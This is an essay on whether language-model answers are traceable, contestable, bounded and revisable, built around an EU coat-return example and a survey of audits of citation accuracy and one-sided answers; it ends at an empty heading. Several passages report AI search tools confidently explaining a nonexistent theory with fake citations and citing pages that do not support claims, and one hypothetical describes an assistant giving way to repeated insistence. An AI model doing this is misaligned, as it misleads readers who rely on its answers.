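# Traceability, contestability and revisability of language model answers

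## Four properties of an answer

Traceability lets a reader check an answer, contestability lets them dispute it, explicit bounds let them see where it stops holding, and revisability lets them get it changed. These properties matter for language models because a model's answer can be correct without having any of them.

Take an everyday question: "How long do I have to return a coat I bought online?" One answer is "You have 14 days." Another is longer:

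> Under Article 9 of EU Directive 2011/83/EU, you have 14 days from delivery to tell the shop you are withdrawing from the purchase. Under Article 14, you then have up to 14 more days to send the coat back. These rules cover consumers who buy from a trader at a distance, for instance on a website. Article 16 excludes a coat made to your measurements. You may have longer if the shop never told you about this right or if its own terms are more generous. This answer will need changing if the EU amends these articles.

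For most people who buy a coat from a web shop in the EU, both answers are correct. The short answer is closed, meaning that it is presented as complete and gives no grounds, limits or conditions for withdrawing it. The long answer is open, and a reader can examine its parts in ten minutes.

### The coat answer against the law

The relevant law is the Consumer Rights Directive, which requires each EU country to write certain rules into its national law. According to the European Commission's *About the directive*, countries may not make these rules stricter or looser unless the directive allows it. The same answer can therefore serve buyers in Lisbon and Helsinki.

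The wording is in EUR-Lex's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the version that the EU's legal database compiled after the amendments of 2022. Under Article 9 a consumer can withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the count starts on the day the buyer takes physical possession, and if one order arrives in several parcels, it starts with the last of them. Article 14 deals with the coat itself: the buyer must send it back within 14 days of telling the shop. So someone whose coat arrives on 2 March can write to the shop on 16 March and post the coat on 30 March. A reader of "You have 14 days" could easily think that the coat had to be back in the shop two weeks after the order, which gets both the starting day and the required act wrong. (Article 13 contains yet another 14 days, this time for the shop, which has to refund the buyer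 within that time but may hold the money until the coat arrives or the buyer proves having posted it.)

The limits in the long answer are also correct. Under the directive, the seller must be a trader and the buyer a consumer, meaning a person acting outside their trade or profession. The European Union's *Returns*, a plain-language guide last checked in April 2026, says the right doesn't cover purchases from private individuals, which matters to anyone buying a second-hand coat on a marketplace. *14 Days to Change Your Mind*, a guide from the German office of the European Consumer Centres, says Lithuania is the only country where the 14-day right extends to in-store purchases, though many retailers elsewhere have their own return policies.

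Article 2 limits the exception for made-to-measure goods to "non-prefabricated goods" made on the basis of the consumer's individual choice or decision. The exception therefore does not cover a coat that was already made when the consumer chose a size.

Article 10 would change the answer most. If the shop doesn't tell the buyer about the right to withdraw, the withdrawal period is extended by 12 months. If the shop provides the information during those 12 months, the buyer has 14 days from receiving it. The answer could also change if the shop offers more than the legal minimum, which Article 3 allows.

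Legislators can also change the text, and recently did. The amendments in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* add an Article 11a, which requires online sellers to provide a withdrawal function with a label such as "withdraw from contract here". Sellers have had to offer it since 19 June 2026, as De Smedt notes in *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. The amendments do not change Articles 9, 14 and 16, so the numbers in the coat answer stayed the same.

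More changes may follow. In November 2026 the European Commission adopted proposals for a Digital Fairness Act and a Simplification Directive, according to its *Digital Fairness Act Proposal*. The second would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, but the examples in EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) concern in-app purchases and digital media subscriptions, not coats. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it.

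### The properties and their test questions

An answer is **traceable** if a reader can follow its claims back to sources or reasoning. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false by itself, and a source is a document outside the model that a reader can check the claim against. A source supports a claim if someone who reads the source would accept that the claim follows from it. Support is judged separately for each claim. For example, Article 9 supports "14 days from delivery to tell the shop" but not "14 more days to send the coat back", which needs Article 14. A single link to the whole directive at the end of the answer would be a poor trace because the reader would have to repeat most of the search.

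An answer is **contestable** if a reader can dispute its grounds and a good objection changes the outcome. Suppose a shop's automated assistant refuses to take the coat back because it was made to measure. The buyer replies that the coat was in stock and quotes the definition in Article 2. If the assistant then accepts the return, its refusal was contestable. A bare "This item cannot be returned" would have left the buyer to guess which ground to dispute. Stating the ground is not enough if the assistant repeats the refusal whatever the buyer says.

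A **bounded** answer states where, when and how surely it holds. In the coat example, the answer applies to a consumer buying from a trader at a distance under EU rules, according to the text now in force. Some parts of the answer are more certain than others. The 14-day period needs no hedging, but it is much less clear whether a stock coat with sleeves shortened to order counts as made to measure. An answer that stated both points with the same confidence would mislead the reader about the second.

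**Revisable ("What would change it?")** A revisable answer changes when its support changes and otherwise stays the same. People tend to forget the second part. An assistant should change its answer if a customer shows that the shop's own terms promise 30 days. If it gives way because the customer insists for the fifth time that it must be 30 days, its answer isn't revisable in this sense, even if the assistant looks flexible.

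The terms come from older fields. Engineers and record-keepers call a part, a measurement or a batch of food traceable when they can follow it back through a chain of records. Engineers also publish the limits within which a component works. Contestability comes from administrative law, where a person who receives an official decision can often demand the reasons for it and appeal. Revisability comes from the logic of belief change, the study of how a set of beliefs should change when new information contradicts part of it.

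### How a model produces an answer

Whether a model's answer can pass these tests depends partly on how the model produced it. A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training makes its replies more like the ones its developers want. The weights don't change in ordinary use.

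What a model has learned about EU consumer law is stored in those weights, but not as a copy of the directive. It probably learned the number 14 from thousands of shop terms, legal blogs and forum complaints, and no label in the weights links the number to any of them. A model can therefore produce "14 days", and even "Article 9", correctly without consulting a document. It also can't have learned in training about later events, so the weights of a model whose training ended in the summer of 2026 contain nothing about the November proposals.

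The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents before the model answers and adds their text to the model's input along with the question. The reader then has a specific page to open, and an operator can replace an outdated page without retraining the model. Retrieval does not guarantee that the answer follows the page, or even that the page influenced the answer.

Many current models also write out steps before the final answer, known as reasoning text or chain of thought. For the coat, the steps might include that "online" makes the purchase a distance contract and that the count for goods starts at delivery. These steps give readers something to dispute, but it takes experiments to find out whether they actually produced the answer.

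### True and checkable

An answer counts as checkable here if it gives the reader enough to find out whether it is true without starting the research from scratch. None of the four properties makes an answer true. The table assumes an ordinary coat bought from an EU web shop that informed the buyer properly and offers nothing beyond the legal minimum.

| | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
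| True | "You have 14 days from delivery to tell the shop, under Article 9 of Directive 2011/83/EU." | "You have 14 days." |
| False | "You have 30 days from delivery to tell the shop, under Article 9 of Directive 2011/83/EU." | "You have 30 days." |

The mistake in the false but checkable answer is believable because Article 9 does mention 30 days. It lets countries extend the period to that length for purchases made during a trader's unsolicited visit to someone's home. A reader who opens the article finds both numbers and can see which one applies to a purchase from a website. A reader who is told only "You have 30 days" is more likely to discover the error when the shop refuses to take back the coat on day 20.

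The right-hand column is more uncomfortable because a reader who doesn't already know the law can't tell whether "You have 14 days" or "You have 30 days" is correct. Two readers who do the same thing can end up with different beliefs, one true and one false, depending on which answer they get.

Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, bases a rule for AI systems on this distinction. In high-stakes domains, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate that the public can inspect and contest, such as a set of cited records together with a computation that outsiders can audit. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined", even if its answer would have been correct. For Jülich, a record of getting return periods right 97 times in 100 can at most contribute to a certificate for a particular claim and cannot replace one. The certificate is also dated. An assertion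 can be fully warranted in October and no longer warranted in December because the public record has changed, even though nobody made a mistake.

One objection is that a person holding an unwanted coat wants the right number. A buyer who never opens a citation would do better with an assistant that is right 99 times in 100 without citations than with one that is right 80 times in 100 with them. This objection seems correct, and it is a reason not to treat checkability as a substitute for accuracy. Jülich's rule is largely consistent with it, since the rule covers only domains where outputs can affect things like health, liberty, legal status or public deliberation, and a question about a coat would rarely qualify. The case for checkability grows with the harm an error could do and the number of readers who will check the citations.

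Michael Rowe's *Epistemic accountability*, a note written with education in mind, also separates being accurate now from being open to challenge and verification over time. Rowe lists three checks on ordinary sources: students can question a teacher, readers can trace a textbook's claims to evidence, and human experts lose reputation when they keep getting things wrong. Rowe argues that generative AI lacks all three. This is too sweeping about tracing. Models do invent references, as Rowe says, but a reader can open Article 9 and see that it supports the 14-day claim whether a machine or a lawyer cited it. Rowe's point about reputation is better, though it concerns the speaker and not the answer. A lawyer who gives bad advice about coats risks their reputation, and citing sources doesn't expose a language model to that risk.

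### One property without another

An answer can be fully cited but never revised. A shop's assistant might have a stored answer on how to withdraw from an online purchase, either with the model form or with any clear statement, under Article 11 of the directive in its 2022 version. Every citation opens, and the cited text supports every claim. But online sellers have had to provide the withdrawal function since June 2026, and ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026) had announced the change some weeks before. The stored answer is still true, because Article 11 still stands, but it leaves out the easiest way to withdraw, and the buyer couldn't tell that from its references.

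An answer can also have other properties without being traceable. If the shop's staff edit the assistant's answers on the day any rule changes but never show a source, the answers are revisable but not traceable. The answer "Fourteen days, but only for online purchases from a business, and not for made-to-measure clothes" is usefully bounded, though it cites no source. And if an assistant updates itself from the official text every night but gives the buyer no way to object that it has misread the facts of a purchase, its answers keep up with the law but can't be contested.

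Contestability depends on the other properties more than any of them does, since it is hard to dispute grounds that nobody has shown. However, the grounds can be given after the answer. A shop could refuse a buyer's request without explanation, give its reasons only when the buyer complains, and then reverse its decision because the reasons turn out to be bad. The original refusal was contestable but not traceable, and its contestability helped only a buyer who complained.

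## What makes an answer closed

A closed answer, such as "You have 14 days" in the coat example, seems complete but gives no grounds, limits or conditions for retracting it. It can also omit rival views held by informed people. The coat answer has no such views to omit, because nobody seriously disputes the length of the withdrawal period. Answering this way does more harm on a question like whether a city should ban cars, where informed people disagree.

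An answer can also be closed in one respect and open in the others. Suppose a briefing on car bans cites a good source for every claim but omits the main opposing argument. A reader could check every sentence without learning that there was anything to dispute.

### Short, confident and wrong answers

Length doesn't determine whether an answer is closed. "14 days from delivery to tell the shop (Article 9), unless it was made to measure" gives a ground and a limit in sixteen words, while a 2,000-word briefing can leave out the whole opposing case.

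Stating an answer confidently does not make it closed. If a properly informed buyer received a coat on 2 March, an assistant can say without hedging that 16 March is the last day to withdraw, and cite the relevant article of the law. A hedged answer such as "It's probably around two weeks, but this can vary" would be worse. It sounds modest, but it is closed because it doesn't tell the reader what the period depends on.

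An answer can be both closed and true, as "You have 14 days" is. A developer could therefore halve a model's error rate without making its answers any less closed.

### Sealed knowledges

Nora Lindemann calls something similar "sealed knowledges" in *Chatbots, search engines, and the sealing of knowledges* (2024). In Guo, Duan and Wang's summary of the idea (*From Explanatory Closure to Constrained Narrative*, 2026), a chatbot or search engine can compress many disputable views into one direct answer that seems complete. Lindemann developed the point in a talk that Bruns reported in *Understanding the Relationality of LLMs in Online Search* (2025). On this account, knowledge belongs to particular people in particular situations, and information is what remains once someone has broken it down to pass it on, while language models detach knowledge from the people who have it.

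In *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) gives the example of a medical query that returns links to a university medical center, the health site WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a forum for people with similar problems. Someone who sees these links can judge each source, gradually learn which to trust, and might also join the forum. They lose those opportunities if they get one paragraph blended from all four sources, even if the paragraph is correct.

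Some omission is unavoidable. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) points out that conversational search builds an answer by including some information and leaving out the rest, but so does an encyclopedia entry or a lawyer's letter. Criticizing an answer for this seems fair mainly when it gives no sign that anything is missing.

### An answer full of hedges

Guo and colleagues describe a case in which adding caution did not make answers less closed. They wrote questions for an imaginary student who has to reflect on how the Museum of Anthropology in Vancouver represents Indigenous peoples. On 22 May 2026 they put these questions to the free version of ChatGPT, in four dialogues of four exchanges each. They searched the sixteen replies for passages that served a teaching purpose, such as defining or reassuring, and sorted these into five provisional categories. Two of the categories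 are "explanatory closure", for passages that turn an open issue into a sufficient, reusable formulation, and "uncertainty management", for passages that turn hesitation into an acceptable position.

In the second dialogue, the student felt uncomfortable with the topic and asked whether being uncertain meant they didn't understand it. ChatGPT replied that uncertainty "can be a sign that you are thinking critically and sensitively" and gave the student a sentence to express it in the essay. When the student asked for a more responsible way to write, ChatGPT recommended "awareness, humility, and listening", with a six-part framework and another sample sentence. None of this is overconfident, but the student can now hand in a humble paragraph without having worked out what was bothering them or what they would need to find out.

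The trouble with such hedges is that they aren't attached to any claim. A general admission of being an outsider would fit an essay on almost any museum. In the third dialogue ChatGPT did better, suggesting that the student admit that the display might not give "full access to the cultural meanings involved". That names a source and something the source can't settle, so the student could go on to ask who else to consult. (Guo and colleagues give ChatGPT credit for this restraint, but they worry that respectful phrases can also become ready-made.)

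The study covers only sixteen replies from one chatbot on one topic, so it can't show how often models do this. No real student took part, so it also can't show that anyone learned less. Its prompts were designed to draw out such passages, and some practically ordered a closed answer. It is hard to blame the model for giving a concise definition when the student asks for "a concise definition for my assignment". The sample sentence about uncertainty is better evidence because the student had only asked a question. The study does show that an answer can be careful throughout and still closed, so counting cautious words won't find every closed answer.

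### Measuring one-sidedness and overconfidence

Larger audits have to rely on counts. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public AI search tools, including "deep research" modes that read many pages and write a long report. Of these questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. Some are heavily slanted toward one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

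For each debate question, a language model splits the answer into statements and labels each one as for, against or neutral toward the position implied in the question. The answer counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. A language model also rates the confidence of the wording from 1 to 5. On 100 answers, these ratings correlated with human annotators' ratings at 0.72. A one-sided answer counts as overconfident if its wording is rated 5. The table shows results as of August 2025.

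| System | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Copilot's answers almost always gave only one side, but never in the most confident tone. Perplexity's ordinary search mode had both faults, as over 83% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided and more than 90% were very confident.

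Under these scores, a forty-sentence report counts as two-sided if it contains a single opposing sentence. Where the evidence points one way, a one-sided answer may be the right one, and *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) warns that excessive neutrality can misrepresent how views are distributed. The overconfidence score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a two-sided answer full of confident falsehoods would pass.

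*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of answers to 11,000 real Google queries by counting tentative words and words of certainty. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when the model GPT-4o-mini answered from its weights alone, and 1.5% when it searched the web first. In Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, the share was 1.0%. The share of words of certainty, such as "always", fell proportionally less, from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in AI Overviews, so the answers based on search contained less hedging even relative to their expressions of certainty.

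That isn't necessarily bad. A model that has just looked up who won a match doesn't need to write "perhaps", and the word counts don't show whether the evidence justified a hedge. The Google figure also compares two different models, so search alone may not explain it.

Leaving out an answer's limits is a clearer fault. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined answers to questions about baby care and pregnancy. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, the AI Overviews conflicted with the snippets, which are passages Google displays from web pages, on 33% of the queries, and both rarely included medical safeguards. A parent who read only one of two conflicting answers would not have known that they conflicted.

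The most recent of these audits found cautious wording and missing disagreement in the same product. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied Reddit Answers, which summarizes discussions on the forum site Reddit and links to the comments it quotes. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments that the system selected with the rest of the same discussions. Comments whose downvotes at least equaled their upvotes made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected. Comments that Reddit flags as controversial were about one-sixth as common among the selected ones. (Some of this is surely for the best, since people also downvote comments for being rude or wrong.)

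Yet the answers hedged more than the comments they quoted. In a sample of 1,000 questions, hedging words made up 4.0% of the text in the quoted comments and 4.7% in the answers, while words of certainty were slightly less common in the answers. This resembles the museum dialogues on a much larger scale, in that the tone is tentative but much of the dissent has disappeared before the system starts writing. The results also give some support to Lindemann's worry about detaching knowledge from people. "I", "my" and similar words fell from 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the answers, so one person's experience is presented as general advice.

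### Why training may favor closed answers

After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of its answers. They train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. Any wording that raters like becomes more common, whether or not it makes the answers better.

Two studies suggest that raters like confident wording. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), had models write answers that were more or less assertive, and found that annotators were more likely to overlook factual errors in the assertive ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found a bias against answers that expressed uncertainty in the human comparisons used for training.

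Search tools of that period gave confident answers even when they should have expressed uncertainty. *Search Engines Post-ChatGPT* (2024) describes a search for "Jevin's theory of social echoes", a theory that doesn't exist. Perplexity and Arc Search both explained it confidently and backed it with fake citations, where a traditional search engine might have found no match. This doesn't show that raters were the cause, because scoring rules that give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage guessing.

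Raters' dislike of hedging can't fully explain closed answers. It would account for missing expressions of doubt, but not for missing sources or rival views, which raters might well reward. It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT's replies to the museum student in 2026 were full of caution. This is only a guess, but raters may like answers that feel finished, and a kind, polished paragraph of humility can feel as finished as a confident one.

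### Should accurate answers be open?

The argument for openness has three premises: readers can't tell good answers from bad ones by their fluency, someone can catch the errors if the grounds are visible, and catching them is worth the effort. If all three hold, even a very accurate system should give its grounds, because nobody knows in advance which of its answers are bad.

The nonexistent theory illustrates the first premise, since a fluent explanation of it looks just like one of a real theory. Conversation may make this worse, as the Open Data Institute (ODI) reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, warned in November 2025 that conversational interfaces can inflate users' trust.

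But people rarely judge experts by checking the grounds for their claims either. A patient takes a doctor's word without reading the clinical trials. *Answer engines and other communication partners* (Esposito, 2026) argues that people have always exchanged information without seeing into one another's minds, so the opacity of algorithms isn't necessarily an obstacle. Readers could trust a model based on its track record, as they do with a doctor.

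Bender replies that people are accountable for what they say. Another reply, which doesn't depend on blame, is that a doctor keeps notes that a second doctor can read and disagree with. Patients can go without checking because other people can check. I think this only partly answers the objection, since it shows that grounds should be available to somebody, not that every reader must see them.

A good track record can also make readers careless. Bender suggests that a system that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people trust it more and check it less. Over 1,000 questions, the better system makes 50 errors and the worse one 500. If nobody checks the better system, all 50 get through, and the worse system does less damage only if its readers catch over 90% of its errors. That could happen with a system so bad that everyone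 double-checks it, but it seems unlikely in general. Accuracy is still worth having, and the argument for openness is about the 50 errors that remain.

A problem for the second premise is that hardly anyone checks the sources. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study from July 2025 in which users clicked a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. Bender argues that a summary discourages people from reading the documents even when it links to them.

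If everyone reads the same text, it may be enough for one percent of readers to check it. In an encyclopedia with a million readers, 10,000 people would check, and one of them could get an error fixed for the rest. By default, chatbot users don't all read the same text. When Goyal and colleagues repeated a question, Reddit Answers often retrieved different sources and changed its answer accordingly. A reader who catches an error may therefore have caught it only in their own copy. The second premise holds for the few who check, but it holds for everyone else only if the operator collects and acts on the checkers' corrections.

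*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that users want the quickest route to the information they need, which is a sensible preference for most questions. Open answers can also require a lot of reading. In the DeepTRACE audit, GPT-5's deep research mode averaged about 142 statements per answer, and YouChat's listed 57 sources on average and left about two-thirds of them uncited. Few people would read that much for an everyday question, such as how to return a coat.

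Bender tells users who are happy with chatbots only that they should reconsider, which won't persuade someone who just needs to return a parcel. Learning to judge sources is valuable, but a person can reasonably decline to practice it when looking up a return period. The third premise is more convincing if an answer can be open without displaying everything. The phrases "from delivery" and "to tell the shop" are worth including for every buyer because they change what the buyer does and when. The article number matters mostly to a buyer whose shop refuses the return, so it can go behind a link.

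## Whether a cited source supports the claim

A citation helps a reader only if it leads to grounds for the claim. Suppose an assistant tells a buyer "You have 14 more days to send the coat back" and adds a link. The link might lead to an error page or a page about food labels. It might lead to Article 9 of the directive, which covers telling the shop about the return but not sending the coat back. Or it might lead to an anonymous forum comment that gives this deadline but would not convince a shop.

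The cited page has to exist, be on the topic, support the claim and be a suitable source for the question. The checks get harder in that order. A short program can find dead links, but judging whether a source is suitable takes some knowledge of the field.

### Dead links and stray references

In early 2025, many citations led nowhere. That February the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research center at Columbia University, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was easy by design, because pasting any of the excerpts into Google brought up the original among the first three results. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the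 excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Grok 3 produced 154 links to error pages in 200 queries, and more than half of the replies from Google's Gemini cited invented or broken addresses. (The Tow Center ran each query only once, and few people ask a chatbot to identify a paragraph they already have.)

Links have become much more reliable since. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked research reports by 14 models and found that over 94% of the links worked for 12 of them, including two newer Gemini models. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found more dead links in a much larger sample, from 2.1% to 15.5% depending on the model. Not all of the dead links were invented. For example, one model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address that had gone offline months earlier. Both papers used different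 tasks from the Tow Center's, so the figures don't show exactly how much links have improved.

A working link can still lead to an unrelated page. *BizSage* (2026), a paper by the developers of a research agent, compared the agent with rival systems on writing research surveys and looked up every reference. Almost all the cited works existed, but about 40% of the real ones from InternAgent-1.5 came from unrelated fields, which software that looks only for invented references would not have detected.

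### When a source supports a claim

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines a test that a person can apply to decide whether a source supports a statement. A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the part of the source that the system points to. For example, "According to Article 14, you have 14 days to send the coat back after telling the shop" passes, but the same sentence citing Article 9 fails.

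A statement has to make sense by itself before anyone can check whether a source supports it. If a chatbot answers "he was 25 years old" in a conversation about George Harrison, the reader has to fill in who "he" is and when he was 25. The full claim is that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this claim, even though it doesn't state his age.

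How much reasoning the reader may add is a matter of judgment. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and that the times are for the theatrical versions.

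By design, the test does not cover whether the statement *s* is true or whether the source *P* is reliable. For example, "You have 30 days to return a coat" is attributable to a blog post that says so, even if the post gets the law wrong.

### Scoring a coat answer

Having people check every sentence is slow, so researchers often use a model trained to recognize entailment. One text entails another if someone who accepts the first should also accept the second. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that uses such a model to compute two scores. They are called citation recall and citation precision, after standard measures in search research.

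Citation recall measures how many sentences are fully supported by their citations. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages together entail it, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision measures how many citations help support their sentences. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone doesn't entail the sentence but the other cited passages together do.

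Here is a three-sentence answer about the coat, with the articles that it cites:

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have 14 days from delivery to tell the shop and 14 more to send the coat back. | Article 9, Article 14 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| The shop must refund you within 14 days of hearing that you are withdrawing. | Article 13, Article 16 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| You can't withdraw if the shop made the coat to your measurements. | none | 0 | – |

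Recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%, and precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Articles 9 and 14 support the first sentence only when taken together, so both count as relevant. Article 16 adds nothing to the second sentence, since Article 13 covers the refund. The third sentence is true but has no citation. Article 16 supports it, so moving that citation from the second sentence to the third would raise both scores to 100%.

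Both scores count partial support as no support, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge for precision. Suppose the first sentence cites only Article 9, which supports half of it. The sentence and the citation both score 0, and recall and precision both fall to 33%. If the assistant splits that sentence in two, keeping the same information and links, Article 9 fully supports the first half, so recall is 50% and precision is 67%.

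A system can also get an almost perfect citation score by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE scores fluency and correctness as well. None of the 2023 systems came close to a perfect citation score without such copying. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered how and why questions from Reddit, about half of their answers contained something that the cited passages did not support.

### Fourteen models and three checks

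Onweller and colleagues tested later models on a harder task. They gave 14 models 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. Each model worked as an agent, searching the web many times and then writing a report with links. An ordinary program, not a language model, split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program also assigned that link to the uncited sentences before it.

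Each pair then went through three yes-or-no checks: whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. A model judged the second and third. A claim failed the third if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
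|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 shows the problem most clearly. Almost all of its links worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but fewer than half supported the claim they were cited for. A reader who opens a few links and sees relevant pages could easily conclude that the report is well sourced. The three open-source models, including OSS-120B, often failed at an earlier step, producing a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

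In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is one use of an outside program, such as a web search. More research might be expected to give better support, but the share of supported claims fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
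| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues report an average fall of 42 percentage points, which they write as 42%. The fall was 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. At every depth, over 92% of links worked and led to pages on the topic. Their explanation is that the models find good pages but mix up the facts as the number of pages grows. A model that has read more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support in full.

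The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of questions used for each row. In the main comparison, the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, well above its scores at 70 to 150 calls in the second experiment. Chance or the choice of questions may explain part of the last drop.

Some design choices probably make all the support figures too low. The judge compared a claim with one page at a time, so the first sentence of the coat answer, which gets full marks under ALCE, would fail against Article 9 and again against Article 14. The topic check used only the first 5,000 characters of a page. Onweller and colleagues mention this cutoff only for the topic check, but if the support check used it too, any support further down the page would count as missing. In the coat directive, Article 9 comes long after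 the first 5,000 characters.

The judge can be wrong. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 AI researchers judged 80 claims from similar reports and agreed with a model judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%. At that level of agreement, a difference of a few points between two models means little, though the gap between 39% and 77% is probably real.

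Onweller and colleagues work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that could gain business if companies worry about unverified AI reports. Academic audits are therefore a useful comparison.

### Why audits disagree

Two university teams audited Google's AI Overviews and got very different results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the overviews for trending searches into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used 3,611 health questions and estimated that 43.3% of the cited statements lacked support. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, one overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

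Part of the difference comes from the questions. More than a third of the overviews in the first audit were about sports, where a typical claim is a score or a date. The health questions averaged 44 words and often described a whole situation. Support also fell slightly as the health questions became more complex.

The audits also checked claims against different sets of pages. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with the text of every page that the overview cited, typically about eight. Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to the statement in question. Under the first method, all three sentences in the coat answer would pass despite the misplaced Article 16, because the article is cited somewhere in the answer. That method is a reasonable way to find out whether Google invents claims, but the second measures what a reader finds after clicking the link beside a sentence.

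In the health audit, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation, which Agnoli and colleagues left out of the support rate. Counting each as a failure, as ALCE does, would lower the rate from 56.7% to about 40%.

Finally, the judges differed in strictness. Agnoli and colleagues used a model that found support for 54 of 100 sampled statements, while human coders found support for 67. Their 56.7% figure corrects for this, up from a raw 47.1%, but has a margin of error of more than ten points in each direction. The judge in the other audit matched human labels on 98 of 100 claims and overstated the support for the other two.

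In medicine and biology, many citations support only part of a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved research questions. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims, depending on the model. This range is close to the one Onweller and colleagues found, but most of the remaining claims had partial support, and quotations that gave none were rare.

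A common failure seems to be a claim that goes somewhat further than its source, so it would be wrong to conclude that models invent half of what they cite. Xu and colleagues found a small example in an overview that described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon. According to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. This error matters little to most readers, but a similar one about a dose or a deadline could be serious.

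Headlines tend to report the share of answers that are not fully supported. This is usually higher than the share of unsupported claims, because one unsupported claim is enough to count against a whole answer. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found that sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

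### Where a research system loses a citation

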